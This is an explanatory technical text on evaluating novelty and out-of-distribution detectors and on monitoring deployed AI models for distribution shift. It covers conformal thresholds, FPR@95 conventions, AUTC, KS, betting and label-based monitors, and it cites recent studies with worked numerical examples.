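Both methods keep the false-positive rate at or below α on average over many possible calibration samples, but an evaluator has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, use a known result to show how much the real rate can vary. It follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. They confirmed this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each. For α = 0.01, the distribution implies:

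| Calibration documents | Middle 95% of real false-positive rates | False alarms per day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% to 3.6% | 25 to 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 480 to 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 810 to 1,200 |

The real rate can vary more if many of the calibration documents cover the same few events.

The scoring rule must also stay fixed after step 1. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that some detectors don't meet this condition, including ECOD, which did well on text-message spam in an earlier section. A detector that adds every new document to its reference period also fails this condition, so its false-positive rate may differ from α.

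### When ordinary documents change

The threshold is also unreliable if the calibration documents differ from live traffic. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds on training data for 96 combinations of data and model, covering images, text and documents. The intended false-positive rate was 10%, but the actual rate averaged 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out data of the same kind as the test data gave a rate of 10.0%.

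Such a problem may barely change the AUC. In the example with equal spreads, suppose the scores of ordinary documents become 10% more spread out and nothing else changes. The AUC falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, but the 1% threshold produces 1,720 false alarms a day instead of 999. At the 0.1% threshold, false alarms increase from 100 to about 250. False alarms grow by the largest factor at the strictest thresholds because those thresholds depend on the extreme end of the distribution.

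To check for this, an evaluator can look at the p-values of live documents confirmed to be ordinary. About 10% of them should have a p-value of 0.10 or less, 5% a value of 0.05 or less, and so on. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applied this check to a particle physics test dataset. Too many ordinary events had low p-values when the calibration events came from a neighbouring region of the data. The percentages were as expected with calibration events from the same region.

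Reweighting the calibration data corrected the problem in that study, and it can help with documents too. Suppose text messages make up 10% of a company's calibration documents but 40% of its live mail, and the rest of both are emails. Each text message gets a weight of 4, and each email gets a weight of 2/3. This works only if ordinary text messages get the same scores as before. It can't help if the calibration documents include no text messages, because there is nothing to reweight.

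Without labels, nobody can be sure whether high scores come from drift or from a new topic. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical streams. Suppose α is 10%, and 5% of the stream belongs to a new topic whose scores look just like the top tenth of ordinary scores. The high-scoring group makes up 5% + 10% × 95% = 14.5% of the stream. The same stream could arise if every document were ordinary and the scores had drifted upwards. A method that keeps false positives at 10% under drift can flag only 10 of those 14.5 percentage points, so when there is a new topic, it finds at most 69% of it. This is a worst case, and a topic with more distinctive scores would be easier to find.

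Letting the detector update itself can make it perform worse. Balachandran tested a type of detector that stores the strangest-looking inputs and scores later inputs highly if they resemble the stored ones. When novel inputs were rare and came in bursts, the detector filled its store during the quiet periods with ordinary inputs that looked unusual. More than 90% of the stored inputs were ordinary, and the AUC was 0.163 lower on average than without updates.

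### The false-positive rate at 95% true positives

Many papers on OOD detection report FPR@95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. If novel documents are the positives, this is the share of ordinary documents that a detector flags when it finds 95% of the novel ones. For the detector with equal spreads and an AUC of 0.95, FPR@95 is 25%, or nearly 25,000 false alarms a day. The measure is useful where a miss would do serious harm, but few news analysts could use a detector at this threshold. Setting the threshold also requires labelled novel documents.

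FPR@95 also depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. If ordinary documents are the positives, the threshold lets 95% of them pass, and FPR@95 is the share of novel documents that also pass, so a "false positive" is a missed novel document instead of a false alarm. The two versions give the same value when novel and ordinary scores have equal spread, but not in general. For the detector whose novel scores have double the spread, FPR@95 is 35% with novel documents as positives and 15% with ordinary ones.

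The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ordinary inputs as the positive class, and its next version reversed this, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. A false positive is an OOD input that passes as ordinary in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), but an ordinary input that the detector flags in *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

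The difference can easily mislead readers. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports false-positive rates of 60% to 96% on OpenOOD at the usual 95% true-positive rate. Ordinary inputs count as positive there, so these detectors missed most of the OOD inputs but raised false alarms on only 5% of ordinary ones.

### The area under the threshold curve

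A perfect AUC shows that some threshold separates the two groups, but not how precisely someone has to set it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to measure this. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For every threshold from 0 to 1, calculate the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, which is the share of novel documents that the detector misses.
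3. Plot each rate against the threshold and measure the area under each curve.
4. Average the two areas.

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that scores every ordinary document 0 and every novel document 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that doesn't separate the two groups has an AUTC of 0.5.

There is a simpler way to get the same number. A document with a score of 0.3 counts as flagged at all thresholds from 0 to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the area for its group. The area under the false-positive curve is therefore the average score of ordinary documents, and the area under the false-negative curve is 1 minus the average score of novel ones. This gives

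AUTC = [1 − (average novel score − average ordinary score)] / 2.

Suppose detector A gives two ordinary documents scores of 0.1 and 0.3, and two novel ones 0.7 and 0.9. Detector B gives the same documents 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54. Both have an AUC of 1. The AUTC, for which lower is better, is 0.20 for A and 0.48 for B because B's scores for the two groups are closer together. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two groups for A but miss both novel documents for B.

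AUTC's weakness is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching B's scores to run from 0 to 1 lowers its AUTC to 0.17, which is better than A's, even though the ranking is unchanged and thresholds on B's scores can still produce exactly the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. It is a serious problem for detectors whose scores are distances with no upper limit, because one very strange document can make rescaling squeeze all the other scores together.

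They also compared two real image detectors, ODIN and SNGP. The table shows two of the collections of unfamiliar images they used, Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Unfamiliar images | Detector | AUC | AUTC | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | 0.991 | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SNGP | 0.974 | 0.264 | 14.1% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 0.899 | 0.404 | 50.9% |
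| SVHN | SNGP | 0.991 | 0.183 | 5.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many images as ODIN, so AUTC is a poor basis for choosing between detectors. The last column is more useful because its threshold depends only on ordinary images and is the same for both collections, as it would be in a live system. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting results at such a threshold alongside AUTC, and criticise the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each test set.

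Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, tried to fix the problem by ignoring most thresholds. They start with the area between the true-positive and false-positive curves, which equals 1 − 2 × AUTC when taken over the whole range of thresholds. On two collections of industrial photographs, the detector that ranked first by this area ranked only sixth and ninth out of ten by AUC. Their bounded version averages the gap between the curves over a limited range of thresholds, which they set from ordinary scores alone. The lower limit is the median plus twice the typical distance from it, and the upper limit is a score that about 1% of ordinary items should exceed. Stretching all scores evenly no longer changes the result, although uneven transformations still do. But even the strictest threshold in the range has a false-positive rate of about 1%, which is too high for the stream with 100,000 documents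 a day.

### A stable AUC can hide unstable detection

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how much a detector's results depend on the reference examples it compares new inputs with. When they drew different reference samples, the overall AUC barely moved. But in the most extreme case, the detection rate for one family of inputs at a 5% false-positive setting ranged from 0% to 100%, even with the same test inputs. They caution that the variation between reference samples wasn't always larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test inputs.

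Such a jump is possible when all the inputs in a family have nearly the same score. If a topic's documents all score higher than 94% of ordinary documents, their AUC is 0.94, but a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags none of them. If a slightly different reference sample moves them above 96%, the detector flags them all, though the AUC rises only to 0.96. Similar jumps are likely in a newspaper test, where articles on one topic often resemble each other.

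### Choosing an operating point

AUC is still a good way to narrow the candidates. The evaluator can rank the detectors by their average AUC over several planted topics, but should keep the best few instead of only the top one. Suppose scores are normally distributed, and one detector's scores have twice the spread for novel documents as for other documents. With an AUC of 0.93, it finds 54% of novel documents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a detector with an AUC of 0.95 and equal spreads finds 22%. Partial AUC can help identify such cases early.

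The next step is to choose a threshold based on how much the team can read. If it can read 120 of 100,000 documents a day, α should be about 0.1%, because nearly all the flagged documents will be ordinary. With 100,000 calibration documents, the actual false-alarm rate should then lie between about 0.08% and 0.12%, provided that ordinary documents don't change. It is better to draw the calibration documents from several weeks than from a single day. The team could instead read the 120 highest-scoring documents every day. This fixes the workload, but the list will be just as long on days when nothing is new, and it won't get longer when a new topic grows.

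The evaluator then retests the remaining detectors, with their thresholds fixed, on topics and dates not used in the earlier steps. Mittag and colleagues report false alarms and delay separately from AUC because a detector that ranks well may still raise too many false alarms or raise alarms too late. For documents, the results should include the share of each topic that the detector finds, the date of its first correct alarm and the number of false alarms per day when no documents are planted. If the detector finds 22 of 100 planted documents, the 95% interval for its true-positive rate is about 15% to 31%, even if the documents are independent.

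Weak tags are less of a problem at this stage because people can read all 120 flagged documents and check whether the alarms are correct. Misses are harder to count. Vishwakarma and colleagues also have people review a small random share of the unflagged inputs, and give more weight to each OOD input found there. In the example, a 1% sample would mean reading about 1,000 extra documents a day to find, on average, less than one of the 78 that the detector missed. Estimating the miss rate from planted topics takes much less work, but the estimate applies only to topics similar to the planted ones.

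If no detector finds enough emerging documents at the chosen threshold, the team can read more documents or accept noticing new topics later. If the team changes the threshold after seeing these results, it needs to test the new threshold on topics that weren't used in this test.

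## What the test says about monitoring a deployed model

A team that runs an AI model for the public has much the same problem as the company with the complaints. Users send a stream of inputs, and people determine the correct answer for only a few of them. The training data or the inputs from the first weeks after launch serve as the reference period. The team could therefore monitor the stream with the detector that ranked planted topics best.

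A planted-topic test is a limited guide to monitoring a deployed model. It scores single documents, but a monitor usually has to detect a change in the whole stream. It measures how well a detector finds unfamiliar documents, while the team mainly wants to know when the model's answers get worse. Many monitors also take their scores from the model itself, which may not have learned to represent the change.

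### What practitioners and regulators say

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The barriers they list include the difficulty of detecting drift and the lack of good ground truth. They quote researchers who describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

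Workshop participants also wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One participant said it was unclear what to do once a monitor has found an anomaly. How often to monitor is still unsettled. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often drift does harm or which monitors work, so their report is better evidence that monitoring is needed than that any particular method works.

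The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has raised similar questions about medical devices that use AI. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and infrastructure as possible causes of worse performance. The FDA says that tests on past data and static benchmarks may provide a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". A planted-topic test is a static benchmark in this sense. The agency asked what should trigger a closer assessment, and stressed that the request was for discussion and set no rules.

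The FDA treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing, but a monitor may be able to detect one kind of change and not another. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, the inputs change, and a novelty detector can detect that. If doctors revise the definition of a disease, the same patient record may need a different answer. A novelty detector can't detect this change because the inputs look the same as before, as they would if someone swapped the star ratings of reviews without changing their text.

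### Why a weak ranking can reveal a large shift

A monitor can combine many scores, so it needs less information from each. Suppose customers start to write differently, and a new message scores above an old one in 60% of pairs. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the new average is √2 × 0.253 = 0.36 standard deviations higher. A threshold that 1% of the old messages exceed would catch only 2.5% of the new ones.

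The average of 100 scores, however, varies only a tenth as much as a single score. If all 100 messages are of the new kind, their average lies 3.6 standard errors above the old one. A test on the average with a false-alarm rate of 1% would notice this 90% of the time. The chance of noticing it depends heavily on how many of the messages have changed:

| Share of messages that changed | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 10,000 |
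|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 11% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 30% |

An emerging topic resembles the bottom row. If the topic is rare, it may barely move the average score, even with a strong detector. In the earlier stream with 100 novel documents among 100,000, the topic would raise the day's average by only 0.7 standard errors with a detector whose AUC is 0.95. Counting the documents above a strict threshold works better. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector flags about 100 documents on an ordinary day, give or take 10, and about 122 when the topic is present. The monitor should use different summaries of the scores for small new topics and broad changes.

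A population test can work even when the score ranks new documents below old ones, because it can detect falling scores as well as rising ones. For example, the burstiness score ranked articles on US international relations very low, so if they suddenly filled half the newspaper, scores across the paper would drop noticeably.

Large batches also make the test sensitive to harmless drift. With 10,000 inputs, a drift of 0.04 standard deviations would set it off about 95% of the time. These calculations assume that inputs are independent, but messages about the same event are not.

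### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A sliding-window test repeats this kind of comparison as new inputs arrive. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied one to four safety classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a prompt sent to a language model is harmful. With a window of 100 prompts, the test works as follows:

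1. Store the first 100 scores as a fixed reference.
2. Keep the latest 100 scores in a window, dropping the oldest whenever a new prompt arrives.
3. For every possible cutoff, calculate the share of scores at or below it in the reference and in the window. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

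For example, if 95 of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60 of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. A standard significance table would give too low a threshold, because the test runs again with every prompt. Leong instead ran the test on 50 streams that contained no change, recorded the highest statistic in each, and used the 97th percentile of these values as the threshold.

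Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind. The five kinds were paraphrased harmful requests, text in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), long conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules), and requests with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier. The test ran each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of prompt and two window sizes 20 times, for a total of 800 runs.

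The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), raising an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream with no change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, which came before the change, on the matching stream, or both. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across the 20 combinations of classifier and prompt type, the average ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

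These results are for an easy case, because the stream switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the scores would have changed even if the classifier had stayed perfectly accurate. Leong therefore describes the experiment as a test for changes in scores, not for loss of accuracy. In simulated streams where the new prompts made up only a constant share, the KS test needed that share to be 20% to detect at least 80% of the changes, and took 365 prompts on average. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% but took about 930 prompts.

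False alarms are the greater problem. On streams of 500 unchanged prompts, the KS test raised a false alarm 2% to 9.5% of the time, depending on the classifier. A service with 100,000 prompts a day would fill 200 such streams, so the same rates would mean 4 to 19 false alarms a day.

When Leong added harmless prompts about code, creative writing and longer conversations to one classifier's traffic, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new threshold on a sample of this mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. It is unclear whether CUSUM has the same weakness, because its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic approached 100% in one run and barely changed in another.

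### Betting on a change

The KS test monitors a number chosen in advance. This works well if the number changes when the next shift happens, but nobody knows what that shift will be. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that can change what it measures as new data arrive and still limit false alarms.

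They describe it as a game in which a bettor gains money if the stream has changed. In each round, the following happens:

1. Using only earlier inputs, the bettor picks a function that should have higher values after the suspected change. For restaurant reviews, it might be 1 if a review mentions the atmosphere and 0 otherwise.
2. When the next review arrives, the program calculates the function's value for it and subtracts the average value over a calibration set from before any change. The result is the return r.
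3. The program multiplies the bettor's stake by 1 + λr, where λ is small enough that one bad round can't wipe out the stake.

In one experiment, 52% of reviews mentioned the atmosphere before the change and 88% did afterwards. With λ = 0.5, each review that mentions it multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 1.24, and each review that doesn't multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Without a change, the average multiplier is 0.52 × 1.24 + 0.48 × 0.74 = 1.00, so the bettor can't expect to gain. After the change, the average multiplier is 1.18.

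The change could begin at any time, so a new game with a stake of 1 starts at every input. The total of all the stakes, M, starts at zero and follows the rule

M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λ × r(t)).

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a chosen limit. If the calibration average is exact, the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many inputs as the limit, or at least 1,000 inputs for a limit of 1,000. In the restaurant example, a single stake placed when the change happens would typically take about 45 reviews to grow to 1,000, if the bettor already knows to watch atmosphere.

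A calibration average is never exact, so Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee only in the limit as the calibration set grows. But in their experiments, 30 calibration items were enough. The proof also assumes that inputs are independent and that the bettor chooses functions without looking at the calibration set.

They tried several ways of choosing the function, including learning it from text embeddings and having a language model propose yes-or-no questions. On the restaurant reviews, the language model found the right question, and its monitor detected the change faster than any other except one that was given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor that compared reviews with sample texts about atmosphere was surprisingly slow, even though its designers knew what would change. Turning a known change into a good fixed score is evidently hard.

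The benefit comes more from adapting the measure than from betting. Leong compared the KS test with a simpler betting test that tracks only the average classifier score. When both used the same 500 reference scores, the KS test took an average of 27.5 prompts to detect a change and the betting test took 35.7. The betting test had earlier done better on weak, gradual changes, but that advantage disappeared once the KS test had as much reference data. Evaluators comparing monitors should therefore give them the same reference period.

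Zhou and colleagues also monitored a tool that drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known update of the tool's model, and the adaptive monitors again detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The alarm was correct, but the change it detected wasn't a problem. Many of the rheumatologists who used the tool said the update had improved the notes, which were better structured and had less unnecessary text.

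### Looking for worse answers without labels

To avoid such alarms, a monitor needs some evidence about the model's errors. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for it in disagreement between versions of the model. If several versions fit the training data about equally well but give different answers to a new input, the training data do not settle what the answer should be. Their method, called D3M, has three stages:

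1. Train the model so that its last layer is a probability distribution over many slightly different layers. Each draw from the distribution gives an alternative set of answers.
2. Take a batch of inputs from data like the training data and find the alternative that disagrees most often with the model's usual answers. Record its rate of disagreement, and repeat this for many batches.
3. Do the same with a batch of live inputs. Raise an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is above, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

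For example, if one alternative disagrees on 9 of 50 live inputs, its disagreement rate is 18%. If 90% of the recorded rates were below 14%, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs no labels after launch and no access to the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often it detected the shift from 10, 20 or 50 inputs, with the false-alarm rate set to 10%. Detectron also uses disagreement, but it needs the training data and trains more models during monitoring. CTST trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, so it tests for any difference, harmful or not.

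| Dataset | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| | CTST | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Newly collected photographs of the same objects | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| | CTST | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
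| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| | CTST | 11% | 59% | 59% |

The photographs are the clearest argument for using disagreement. The model makes more mistakes on the new ones, but they look so similar to the old ones that CTST almost never detects a difference. D3M is unreliable on the heart data, where its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten training runs. A team that trains the model only once may therefore get a much worse monitor than the table suggests.

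Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a harmless shift in a hospital dataset. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it growing shares of patients outside that range, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected it. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one harmless shift. D3M could also miss a drop in performance, because its alternative models share everything except the last layer and may all make the same mistake.

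### Adding a few labels

Even a few labels give much more direct evidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a second model. The second model's labels are weak ground truth, and the human labels measure how far off they are. In its simplest form, the estimate of the monitored model's error rate is

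error according to the second model on unlabelled inputs + (true error − error according to the second model) on labelled inputs.

Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, they imply 13%, but the true rate is 18%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 12% gives an estimate of 17%. The estimate is correct on average however poor the second model is, though a better model makes it more precise. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of the live ones. If people label only the answers that users complain about, the correction will be wrong.

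The monitor tracks the model's average error since launch. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of that average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the error at launch by more than a set tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. They set this limit at 25%, which is quite lenient.

In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. In the first task, a model classified images that gradually became noisier. In the second, a language model answered questions that became harder from step 200 onwards.

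| Task | Average error passes the tolerated level | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labelled data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The second model's labels reduced the delay by about 20% on the images and 12% on the questions, which is useful but modest. The monitor still needed 220 human labels after the questions had caused too many errors. A method that used no labels raised no alarm on the noisy images during the experiment.

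Averaging errors since launch also makes the monitor react more slowly as the system ages. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 100 steps, the average passes 15% about 33 steps later. If the jump comes after 1,000 steps, the delay is about 333 steps. Even a monitor that knows every true error has these delays. Zhang and colleagues chose this average as the target because they want to detect lasting deterioration, but a team that has to react to a sudden failure needs a different one.

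### When an AUC near 0.5 is still useful

Teams may also want to know which individual predictions to distrust. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 OOD detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, such as the refractive index. They trained each model without one group of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, then measured whether the detectors ranked that group as less familiar. Across 264 combinations of property, model and group, the best detector had a mean AUC of only 0.531.

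The scores still contained some information about errors. When Yu and colleagues withheld predictions for the materials that a detector scored as most unusual, they removed large errors somewhat more often than by withholding predictions at random. On a scale from 0 for random choice to 1 for always withholding the worst predictions first, the detectors' results ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. The detectors therefore missed most bad predictions, but they were more helpful than their AUCs suggest.

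The labels are a likely reason for the difference. The label "carbide" identifies a type of material but doesn't show whether the model is wrong about it. The models made larger errors on the left-out group in only 153 of the 264 combinations. In those 153, the detectors' AUCs tended to rise with the size of the error. For the best detector, AUC was about 0.18 higher for each doubling of the ratio of error on unfamiliar materials to error on familiar ones, and this relationship explained 45% of the variation in AUC. However, nobody can use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires the correct answers.

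Sometimes the features a detector receives do not contain the information that separates familiar materials from unfamiliar ones. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on labels for the two groups had an AUC of about 0.50 when it used the model's features. A model that predicts how strongly a material resists compression may need only coarse information about density and bonds, so it may discard the details that identify a carbide, and no distance calculated from its features can then recover them.

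### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this a general flaw. Most OOD detectors for classifiers measure either how far an input's features are from those of the training data or how uncertain the classifier is about its answer. Li and colleagues argue that neither measure indicates whether an input comes from a different distribution.

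They argue against using distance because a classifier that only has to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what makes a dog different from both. When they trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used a common distance measure to detect dogs, the AUC was 0.537, because the model's features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

They also found that in larger models trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, only a few feature directions help separate a given set of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, and the rest add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them well before knowing what the shift will be.

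A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of novelty in two ways. The classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat even though it has seen thousands of blurred cats, and it may confidently label a dog as a truck even though it has never seen a dog. Li and colleagues examined larger models, ensembles and training with examples of outliers, and concluded that none of these removes the mismatch between uncertainty and novelty.

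One reply is that monitoring often doesn't require knowing where an input came from. The team wants to catch wrong answers, and the classifier may well be wrong about the blurred cat, so a person should check that photograph. The materials results support this, since scores that barely identified unfamiliar materials still helped to find bad predictions. Another reply is that a population test cancels out some of the confusion, because blurred cats were also present in the reference period and affect the test only if they become more or less common.

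Neither reply helps when the classifier confidently labels a dog as a truck. If the dog's features and score both look ordinary, a monitor that relies on them can't detect it, however many such dogs arrive. Detectors that use word counts avoid part of the problem because they keep every word, even those that didn't help with an earlier task. But they also give weight to irrelevant words. The objection is therefore strongest for monitors that use only the deployed model's own features or confidence. A team can reduce the risk by adding a score from a different source.

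### Which parts of the document test carry over

The ranking test is still useful when people review single inputs. If a team can read 100 of a day's prompts, it needs a detector that ranks the right ones at the top, and measuring partial AUC on planted examples is a reasonable way to choose one. AUC on single inputs is a poor guide for choosing a monitor that compares whole batches, because a broad shift may be easy to detect with an AUC of 0.60 and a rare one hard to detect with 0.95.

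A null test works almost the same way on a deployed model. The team runs the monitor on several weeks of ordinary traffic and counts the alarms. This traffic must be separate from the data used to set the threshold. In the safety-classifier study, the stream used to check for false alarms had the same 500 prompts as one of the 50 streams used to set the threshold, so Leong warns that the false-alarm rates are not independent estimates.

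A placebo is as useful for a monitor as for a document test. The long conversations in Leong's experiment were supposed to hide a harmful request inside harmless text. But the program passed on only the first 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 texts the classifiers received no harmful text. The monitor still reacted within 25 to 47 prompts on average, much as it did to the other changes. A second stream of long but harmless conversations would have shown how much of the alarm was due to their form. Every monitor should be tested this way, because longer inputs are a common change.

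Gradual injection is also useful for testing a monitor, because a sudden switch makes the monitor look better than it is. When Leong phased in the paraphrased requests over 50 prompts, the KS test took 94 prompts to raise an alarm. When the phase-in lasted 200 prompts, the test took 210 and missed the change in one of ten streams. The evaluator should vary both how quickly the planted inputs are phased in and their final share of the traffic, since a change that stops at 5% may never set off an alarm.

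### What needs a test of its own

AUC doesn't measure how quickly a monitor detects a change. If the evaluator shuffles the inputs but keeps each one's score, the AUC stays the same. Yet a monitor that gives high scores to the first 50 planted inputs is far more useful than one that gives them to the last 50. To measure delay, the evaluator sets every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, starts a change at a known point, counts the inputs until the first alarm and averages that count over many runs. Runs without an alarm have to stay in the average, or a monitor that detects only obvious changes will look fast. Zhou and colleagues count the delay in such runs up to the end of the stream.

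To test for harm, the evaluator needs correct answers for the planted inputs and at least two kinds of change, one that makes the model less accurate and one that doesn't. The ideal monitor reacts only to the first. In the hospital records, later patients were the harmless change and patients of other ages were the harmful one. A monitor that reacts to every change can still be useful if someone investigates each alarm, but its alarm rate on harmless changes determines the workload.

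Testing whether a monitor detects unforeseen shifts requires whole types of change that played no part in its design. For example, the evaluator might choose the monitor's settings using new topics and paraphrases, then test it on a new language and longer inputs. Keeping a planted topic out of the tuning data follows the same principle, but types of change are harder to hold out because they are fewer and less alike than newspaper topics. Even then, the evaluator can plant only changes that somebody has thought of.

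For the rest, the team has to keep checking a random sample of live answers. Suppose it checks 100 a week, the normal error rate is 5%, and it raises an alarm at 11 or more errors. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1% each week. If the error rate rises to 15% for any reason, the chance of an alarm that week is about 90%. If it rises only to 7%, the chance is about 9%, so the team would need more labels or several months to notice.
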